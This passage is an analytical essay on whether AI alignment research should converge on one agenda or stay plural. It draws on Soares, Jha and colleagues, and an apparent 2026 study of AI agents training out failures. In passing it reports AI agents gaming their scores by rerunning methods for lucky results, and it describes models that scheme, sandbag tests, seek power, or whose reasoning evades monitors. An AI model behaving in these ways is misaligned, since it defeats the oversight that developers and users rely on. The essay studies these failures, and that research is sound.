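Nobody knows yet whether the recommended pair would work together. Companies usually train most of a model's abilities first and shape its behaviour afterwards, while debate and iterated amplification assume that both happen in one process. The study also leaves out evaluations, monitoring and governance, which Dung and Mai consider promising as further layers because they work so differently from the techniques it covers.

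They also see value in techniques that nobody uses yet. If AI systems began to resist being shut down, developers would be glad to have a tested way of training systems that don't. The earlier argument from changing success rates applies here to a technique that has to be ready before the rates change.

### Whether today's methods will carry over

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that most plans in the field failed to address the same problem. He expected that when an AI system becomes generally capable, its abilities will carry over to new areas but its alignment will not. He called this the sharp left turn. He compared it to evolution, which shaped people to have children, yet people went on to invent birth control.

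Soares reviewed about a dozen proposals with this in mind. He wrote that people who hope to train AI to be truthful have not explained why truthfulness would survive the turn any better than other trained habits. Others would train a second system to report what the first one knows, but he warned that the first may develop concepts the second can't read. He thought that Eric Drexler's plan to divide AI into narrow services tried to avoid the problem. He made an exception for John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, which concerns whether all capable minds use the same format for concepts, and for some of the mathematical theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant. He also endorsed interpretability, but doubted that it would be good enough in time.

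He argued with imaginary versions of the people he criticised, showed the drafts to only a few of them, and warned that he was probably misrepresenting them. But if he was right, the field resembled the one in the earlier arithmetic, where the answer needs two parts and everyone is working on the same one.

Soares expected Wentworth's agenda to fail, but wrote that a hundred fairly uncorrelated agendas with the same prospects might put the odds in humanity's favour. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. If all hundred depended on one assumption with a 5% chance of being true, the chance of any succeeding could not exceed 5%.

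His claim is out of date as a description of the field. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety links 29 agendas to the problem of goals that don't carry over to new situations, more than to any other problem on its list. But that count doesn't show that any of them would survive a sharp left turn, which was his standard. Dung and Mai give some support to his expectation of failure. They judge that six of the seven techniques they assess are vulnerable to dangerous generalisation and four to leaps in ability. The support is limited because he and they draw on some of the same sources for their worries about deceptive AI.

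Agendas do contradict each other about whether AI progress will be smooth. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* lists the assumptions that steering depends on in its *Inference-time* entry, including that language models might scale to general intelligence and that "things are generally smooth". It lists the same assumptions for inoculation prompting, which asks a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't start misbehaving everywhere. If progress turns out not to be smooth, both agendas lose their justification, although they are different techniques.

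Other researchers expect the opposite. People who work on what the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* calls high-actuation spaces think that methods such as steering won't transfer if later AI runs on a different kind of computation. They want to infer a system's goals in a way that doesn't depend on what it runs on. They don't logically contradict the people who work on steering, since "if the computation changes, steering will fail" and "the computation may not change" can both be true. The two groups expect different futures, and a funder who is unsure which will happen can back both.

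Dung and Mai disagree more sharply with Soares about representation engineering. They think it will probably work on systems of any ability, because it finds the parts of the network that produce a behaviour. Soares expects tools that read a model's concepts to fail when the model starts to think in new ones. He compares this to scanning animals' brains throughout evolution and then trying to read abstract mathematics from a human brain. Dung and Mai admit in their introduction that representation engineering might fail if dangerous behaviour isn't linked to stable internal representations, but they don't include that condition among their seven, so their "safe" verdict seems too generous. If Soares is right, the pair they recommend, representation engineering and debate, shares two weaknesses, since debate is also vulnerable to leaps in ability.

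Researchers should eventually learn who is right as systems become more capable, but perhaps not early enough. If progress is smooth, they can watch each method gradually succeed or fail. Soares says that, on his view, people will get little more advance evidence than they already had in 2022.

### Agendas with different targets

Some agendas are complementary because they address different problems. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares separates the question of how to aim a highly capable AI at anything from the question of where to aim it, and says the first looks harder to him. Research on how AI should respect the values of different cultures addresses where to aim it, while research on keeping a model's goals fixed in new situations addresses how. Success at one would not remove the need for the other, because an AI is dangerous if it reliably pursues a bad goal or drifts away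 from a good one.

Groups are harder to reconcile when they disagree about what alignment is. Jha and colleagues argue that anyone who uses the word has to say what they want to align and with what. They find three main answers in the machine learning literature.

| Concept | What researchers want to align | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that they can measure on particular tasks | What the developers intend |
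| Social judiciousness | AI systems as people actually use them | A moral or social standard from outside |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable AI | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

A system can satisfy one definition of alignment and fail another. A recommendation system that maximises clicks, as its designers wanted, is reliable at its task even if it gets people addicted. Some researchers would call it aligned, and others would call it a textbook case of misalignment.

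Jha and colleagues' main example of work that helps under one concept and harms under another is reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. Researchers who worry about misinformation want fewer of them. But a model with a more accurate picture of the world may also understand its own situation better, which could help it scheme against its supervisors or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Researchers who fear a takeover may therefore object to the improvement unless developers also take countermeasures. Much of the harm that worries the first group comes from incompetent AI, while the second group worries about very competent AI.

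This is a case of undermining, but nobody has shown how large the effect is. Jha and colleagues themselves leave open how far interventions that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a scheming model would need. The effect may matter little if developers are making models more capable anyway.

They consider the objection that all three concepts belong to one broad ideal of alignment, and reply that no single ideal could unify them because some work advances one and sets back another. That doesn't follow. Aspirin helps prevent heart attacks and can cause stomach ulcers, yet a healthy heart and a healthy stomach are both parts of good health. The conflict does show that someone has to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and the meaning of "alignment" doesn't determine that choice.

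Jha and colleagues also deny that the disagreement is only about values. Since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, they argue, researchers who prefer the other concepts must find a takeover implausible. That doesn't follow, because a researcher might think a takeover quite possible and still work on bias because she knows how to make progress there. But some of the disagreement is clearly about facts, and evidence could reduce that part.

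A milder objection is that the three kinds of work rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several concepts, such as removing harmful material from training data or having outsiders evaluate models, but reply that anyone who claims broad harmony has to argue for it. They also have to argue for their own view, because a few examples of conflict don't show that conflict is common.

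Their advice is mostly to say clearly which kind of alignment one means. Researchers should give the measurable proxy they study, such as a model's apparent preferences, its own name. They should admit how far their work depends on speculation about the future, and distinguish harm caused by biased training data from harm that powerful people do with AI. They should also separate policy goals from technical ones. Someone who fears that people will gradually lose influence to AI may want models that flatter their users less, but a model that readily overrules its users gives more power to the company that made it. Researchers should explain all this to governments. The EU's AI Act mentions alignment with human intent without separating these concepts, so officials might order a test for demographic bias when they are worried about a system that can copy itself.

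Jha and colleagues also want the major conferences to give each kind of alignment research its own reviewers. They cite a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that researchers on AI ethics and on AI safety mostly cite their own side. Specialists would probably judge technical details better. But if Longino is right that members of a community rarely criticise an assumption they all share, separate reviewers would make it easier for each side to keep ignoring the other's objections.

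## Which policy fits alignment research

Transient diversity fits alignment research if all the agendas have the same aim, researchers can learn which one achieves it best, and the field has too few people and too little money to keep working on the rest. The field would then be in the position of Zollman's scientists and should settle on one agenda once researchers have tested them. Permanent pluralism fits if the agendas cover different parts of the problem, people need all of the parts solved, and they can legitimately want different things from AI. In that case, the field should keep its agendas for as long as the problem lasts. A mixed policy would keep the parts of the problem separate and have researchers converge on the best method for each.

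### One aim

A broad enough definition of AI safety gives all the agendas one aim. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This definition puts philosophers who ask whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power in the same field as engineers who build tools to detect anomalies. It also includes work on algorithmic bias and misinformation, which many people have treated as marginal.

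But the argument for convergence needs an aim specific enough for researchers to rank agendas by it. Dentists and heart surgeons both reduce the harm that disease causes, but that aim is too broad to justify choosing one field over the other. Once researchers make the aim more specific, they stop sharing it, as Jha and colleagues found when they compared work on reliability, social harm and takeover. Small groups are more likely to share a specific aim. Everyone who wants to stop models from agreeing with their users' mistakes could probably agree on what a better model would do.

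### Ten failures with a score

Researchers call this habit of agreeing with the user sycophancy. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to train ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, out of much smaller language models. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed | Methods tried |
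|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 44 |
| Deception | Says what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% | 163 |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% | 151 |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that comes wrapped in a trick | 67% | 152 |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 170 |
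| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information when it should not | 57% | 209 |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% | 162 |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | 200 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | 188 |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to what the user believes | 26% | 221 |

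For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a method, wrote it up before seeing any result, trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and shared the score with the others. The agents were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues threw out any method that clearly damaged the small model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

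The "gap closed" is the share of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that training closes. A model that starts at 0.4 and reaches 0.7 has closed half the gap. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product. Closing 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on the other counts as 40%. Closing 90% on one and nothing on the other counts as zero, so an agent could not score well by fixing only the easy benchmark.

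This gave everyone a single scale, as in Zollman's model. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, their results did not generalise. The scores still missed some side effects. The winning methods made the small models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about ten points in five of them. They passed because the check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A monitor also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, but none of these became a winning method.

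Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours, and together they supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

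The comparison favors the agents. The people never learned how their ideas had done, while the agents could learn from about 150 attempts, and the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. Averages also make the difference look larger than it was. In its summary, Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six researchers closed 20%, but that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Thirty agent runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that didn't.

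### How varied the methods were

The agents working on any one failure mostly used the same kind of method, though the most common method differed from one failure to another. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own unflattering answers, a technique from a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer better answers to worse ones.

To measure variety, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families and calculated how evenly the agents spread their attempts. A value of 0 means every attempt came from one family, and 1 means each family had the same number. The average stayed near 0.5, declining slightly. With eight families, 0.5 is about as varied as an equal split between three. The runs reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of their attempts, but this is weak evidence about the value of variety,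 because early gains are usually the easiest. Runs that explored more broadly didn't score higher, though ten runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

Five copies of one model that read the same survey and see each other's scores are the kind of group that locks in most easily in Zollman's simulation. These agents did respond to evidence. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, they switched to another kind of training about halfway through, when it began to do better. Chen and colleagues also ran two searches in which the agents could use only methods that a judge (another AI model) considered novel enough. On the benchmarks, the novel methods did at least as well as the usual ones. In a separate audit, in which an AI model tries to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation, the novel method was worse on sycophancy but much better on power seeking, so the 95% who agreed about power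 seeking had apparently missed something.

These are single runs, but they are better evidence about AI researchers than the ulcer story that *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) uses to argue for sustained exploration. They provide more support for rewarding some agents for novelty than for cutting communication. When the agents working on sycophancy couldn't see each other's results, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than that.

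Researchers can learn which method is better, sometimes within two days, if they have a score that everyone accepts and that predicts results elsewhere. Even then, a small share of effort should go to methods that look worse.

### Systems that do not exist yet

Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), about an earlier experiment, treats what to do once models are smarter than people as a separate question. The August study took a small step towards that question. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, and closed 65% of the gap on the audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, closes 72%. But Opus 4.8 is barely ahead of Sonnet 5 on the index that Chen and colleagues used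 to compare the models' abilities, at 158 to 156.

Experts who look at this kind of progress draw opposite conclusions. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article from early 2026, reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. David Dalrymple (davidad) cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to break down once models become superhuman. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) takes a position in between, using graphs that illustrate intuitions to argue that more capable models are better aligned on several measures but not by enough to match the higher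 stakes.

Current evidence can do little to settle whether today's alignment methods will work on superhuman systems. Suppose one researcher is 90% sure that they will, and another is 10% sure. A method then succeeds on a new model, and both researchers think this success was one and a half times as likely if the methods will carry over as if they won't. The first should now be 93% sure and the second 14%. Ten such results would bring the second researcher to 87%, but only if the results were independent, which successes on similar models are not.

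If most of the field came to agree that current methods will carry over to superhuman systems, the agreement might only reflect whom the companies had hired. Lasting disagreement would be no better a sign, because two camps can argue for years without testing anything. Zollman's reason for ending diversity doesn't apply to these claims yet, since nobody is collecting the evidence that would justify agreement. His reason for having diversity doesn't fully apply either, because researchers don't find out how well an agenda will work on superhuman systems by pursuing it.

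Researchers can build better tests, though. Some deliberately create misaligned models, which they call model organisms after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study, and check which techniques catch or correct them. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic values these models because researchers can try something, fail and try again. A technique that fails on a model organism will probably not do better on a more capable system, so the tests can at least rule out some techniques.

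### Merits that change

Convergence is also risky because a method that works now may stop working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that the reasoning of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor than that of the model before it. If the whole field had agreed to rely on monitoring models' reasoning, it would now need other methods, and would find them sooner if someone had kept working on them. OpenAI concludes that people need to develop ways of auditing models that don't depend on reading their reasoning.

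In the earlier arithmetic, success rates changed for reasons nobody in the field controlled, but developers have some control over how well monitoring works. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies might copy and extend the design OpenAI used for Astra, so the future success of monitoring depends partly on what companies decide to build. Money spent on persuading developers to keep reasoning readable may therefore protect monitoring better than money spent on improving the method.

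### Scarce people and money

Resources are scarce, as the premise says, but some are scarcer than others. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Computing can still be expensive. In each of their two largest runs, twelve agents used eight chips apiece for a week, or about 16,000 chip-hours. If agents take over the work that has a score, the scarcest resource may be people who can devise good scores, and the field would want more of them whichever agenda it preferred.

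Scarcity also doesn't imply that a funder should put everything into the best agenda. When each extra person on an agenda adds less than the one before, dividing a small budget may still be best, although a short deadline or an agenda that needs a critical mass of people strengthens the case for concentrating it.

Converging on one agenda would be the wrong policy if agendas that won on current measures often did worse on later models than agendas the field had dropped. It would also be wrong if the winning agenda worked well but did not address some serious kinds of failure. Researchers can look for both problems now by repeating old comparisons, including the methods that lost, on each new generation of models.

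### The argument for lasting plurality

Separate failures don't need separate agendas if one training recipe can reduce ten of them at once, as some did in the two largest runs of the August study. Only deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty came from the study's original ten failures, and the new ones included self-harm and child safety. On a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 116 of 340 attempts improved all ten. On another with 72 billion, 141 of 227 did. The study also found that the favoured method differed from failure to failure, which seems to support the pluralist's claim that agendas cover different parts of the problem, but the two largest runs weaken that support.

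The study better supports the same claim about larger parts. The agents worked on training methods, but they depended on benchmarks and audits that evaluation researchers had built. In the main experiments, 24% of their methods also used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity. Better training methods would still have needed the benchmarks, because without them nobody would have known that the methods were better.

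It is less certain that people need all the parts. If Garriga-Alonso is right, some agendas for superhuman systems are solving a problem that won't arise, but if Leike and Greenblatt are right, the field needs those agendas more than its current successes suggest. A funder doesn't have to know who is right, because a second part can be worth working on even if it probably won't be needed. This doesn't justify funding every agenda, though. An agenda's supporters should be able to name a failure that the other agendas wouldn't address.

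The two largest runs also give an example of a legitimate difference in aims. A model that refuses more requests looks safer but is less useful, so Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made the model refuse more harmless requests than before training. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best method that obeyed this rule scored 21.61 on a scale that rewards improvement across all ten failures. Another method scored 48.02 and did better on nine of the ten, but broke the rule. Someone running a service for children might prefer the rejected method, while someone running a service for doctors might find it useless, even if they agreed on every measurement. Chen and colleagues had to choose a limit before the agents started, and they could not have determined the right limit by running more experiments.

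In other disagreements, facts and aims are harder to separate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe the complaint that AI safety researchers divert talent and money away from harms that AI already does, mostly to marginalised people, and towards catastrophes that may never happen. A critic could accept a safety researcher's estimate of every probability and still give present harms more weight. Most critics probably also think the catastrophes are less likely than safety researchers do, and evidence could narrow that part of the dispute. The pluralist's premise applies only to the disagreement that would remain.

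A policy of permanent pluralism would be wrong if one agenda made the others unnecessary, for instance if interpretability advanced so far that nobody needed evaluations. It's harder to say what would count against keeping a particular agenda, because its supporters can always reply that critics are judging it by the wrong aim. A reasonable condition for keeping it is that supporters say in advance what result would disappoint them. If an agenda misses its own targets for years and nobody outside it uses its results, its different aim does not justify continuing to fund it.

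### The debate about a paradigm

Alignment researchers have had their own version of this argument, mostly in online forums. Many described the field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning it did not yet have the kind of shared framework Kuhn thought a mature science works within.

In 2022 one contributor called for deliberate work towards agreement on the field's foundations. In most sciences, rival frameworks predict different results, and scientists eventually drop the ones that experiments contradict, as physicists stopped using classical mechanics to describe very small objects. But alignment researchers disagree about AI systems more capable than any that exist, and they might get only one chance to align the first of these. Ordinary research might therefore never show which frameworks are sound. The contributor suggested that researchers state the assumptions behind their agendas, invite others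 to attack them, and hold conferences on them. The contributor did not call for everyone to join the same agenda, and also suggested inventing new ones.

Adam Shimi, who has written about how alignment researchers produce knowledge, divided the task of making AIs well-behaved into three parts: specifying which AIs, defining "well-behaved", and solving the resulting problem. He wanted several paradigms for each of the first two parts, while other people tried to solve the problem under each set of answers. He thought that if the field adopted one paradigm about a basic idea such as agency, it might wait decades for something useful, and that if it fixed one definition of the problem, it would be choosing before anyone knew which definition was right. One reader replied that his proposal was itself a way of giving the field a paradigm, and Shimi largely agreed.

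Other contributors doubted that the field was pre-paradigmatic at all. One, an alignment researcher from outside the effective altruism movement, had met the idea almost only in that movement and on neighbouring forums. This researcher pointed out that plenty of people already chose a framework and designed something within it, and that funders who want pre-paradigmatic work give researchers a reason never to get past that stage. Another contributor thought people had misread Kuhn. In this contributor's reading, a paradigm wins by solving problems the whole field considers pressing, so researchers should work on such problems instead of explaining their frameworks to each other.

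The last suggestion is the most practical. As the August study shows, anyone can check whether a method reduces sycophancy, whatever framework they prefer. But Soares's argument implies that the study's ten failures are not the hard part of the problem, so people who agree with him have little reason to accept a framework because it solved them.

Some researchers also now find one reason for the 2022 proposal weaker. Leike argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, and Garriga-Alonso thinks they can fail many times and learn from it. According to Transformer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of the field, and others still fear that there won't be enough time for this. If Leike and Garriga-Alonso are right, experiments will settle more of the disagreement than the 2022 contributor expected, but if Yudkowsky is right, it remains important to examine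 assumptions in advance.

By 2025 the question had widened to whether AI safety and AI ethics should come together. Roytburg and Miller want the two communities to share research programmes and venues, because they think a truly safe system must be just and a just system must be controllable. Jha and colleagues replied in 2026 that proposals to unify them are premature while researchers still confuse different concepts of alignment. Jha and colleagues are right about research programmes, since a merged programme would need one measure of success. But the two groups can attend the same conference without agreeing on definitions, and doing so may help them notice where they use the same word for different things.

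### Converging within each part

The mixed policy resembles Shimi's structure but needs premises of its own. Researchers must be able to tell where one part of the problem ends and another begins, each part needs a measure that predicts what people care about, and progress on one part must not undo progress on another.

The August study supports the last of these for the failures it covered. In the run with the 32-billion-parameter model, the agents' attempts often made one failure slightly worse while improving others. Attempts to improve the whole list of failures made the model more willing to give harmful help in 135 of 340 cases. But the rule against significant setbacks excluded only two attempts in that run and none in the other. The more serious conflict was with helpfulness, which wasn't on the list. This suggests that a field with separate parts needs a shared check on things that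 no part is responsible for. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training a model to behave consistently strengthened its existing bad tendencies, so the parts may not always be this easy to separate.

The premise about measures holds for only some of the field. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Others may appear only when an AI system works on something for days, and researchers would need many long and expensive runs to see them reliably. Without a measure, researchers can't tell which approach to converge on. If they converge anyway, they are likely to choose whatever is popular or easy to publish.

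For failures that researchers can detect with tested measures, the field should let most researchers move to the best method, keep a small share of the effort on others, and repeat the comparison when models change. For claims about superhuman systems, it should keep agendas that rest on different assumptions, since agendas that share an assumption may all fail together. The most valuable work may be inventing tests for these claims, so that the field can treat them like the failures it can already measure.

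Drawing the boundaries between problems is harder. Sycophancy and concealing uncertainty both involve a model saying something it has no good reason to believe, so a researcher could treat them as one problem. If the parts are too large, a method that solves half of one may displace the method that solves the other half. If they are too small, the field funds ten specialists where one general method would have been enough. The large runs suggest that one team could develop training methods for many failures, but not that it could also do the evaluation, and it would be unwise to let a group write the tests for its own work.

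Separate parts of a field also become more divided without anyone planning it. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. They measured co-authorship, though Jha and colleagues describe the study as measuring citations. 5% of the papers supplied more than 85% of the links between the two sides. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 300 best-connected of 4,564 authors, the share of collaborations within one side rose to 90.5%. The subjects are less divided than the people, since about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both sides. A field that adopts the mixed policy should therefore put more effort into keeping the few people who connect its parts than into keeping the parts separate.

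The mixed policy would be wrong if fixes for one part regularly caused failures in another, or if researchers who ignored the boundaries kept finding better methods than the specialists. It would also be wrong if scores on each part kept improving while models behaved no better in use. This last possibility is the most worrying, because every group in the field could report success while it happened. Anthropic acknowledges that audits like the one in the August study are only proxies for real-world misalignment. Researchers could check for this by comparing audit scores with the incidents that companies record after release.

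### One verdict on a release

Developers can't leave every question open, because a company has to decide whether to release a model. That decision requires one verdict, which a company can reach from several methods, though it is sometimes a reason to want consensus. OpenAI's report on Astra, for example, cites tests in which people and automated attackers tried to make the model misbehave, and a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's coding agent, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. OpenAI released the model although the evidence on monitoring had become less favourable, and added further monitoring of how people's copies of the model use tools.

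A company that relies on several methods needs a rule for combining them, and the rule can matter as much as the methods. Suppose it runs five independent tests, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each. If the company releases only models that pass all five, a dangerous model gets through 0.24% of the time. If one pass is enough, it gets through 83% of the time. But the strict rule also holds back 23% of safe models if a safe model fails each test 5% of the time. And if all five tests have the same blind spot, the strict rule may let through nearly as many dangerous models as a single test would.

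Testers can use such a rule without agreeing on what alignment is. An interpretability researcher and an evaluator can each report a pass or a failure by their own standards. But someone has to decide beforehand which failures should stop a release, how many safe models the company is willing to delay, and who can overrule the result. If the company decides this only after seeing the results, its managers can give the most weight to whichever method favours release, and having more methods will make that easier.
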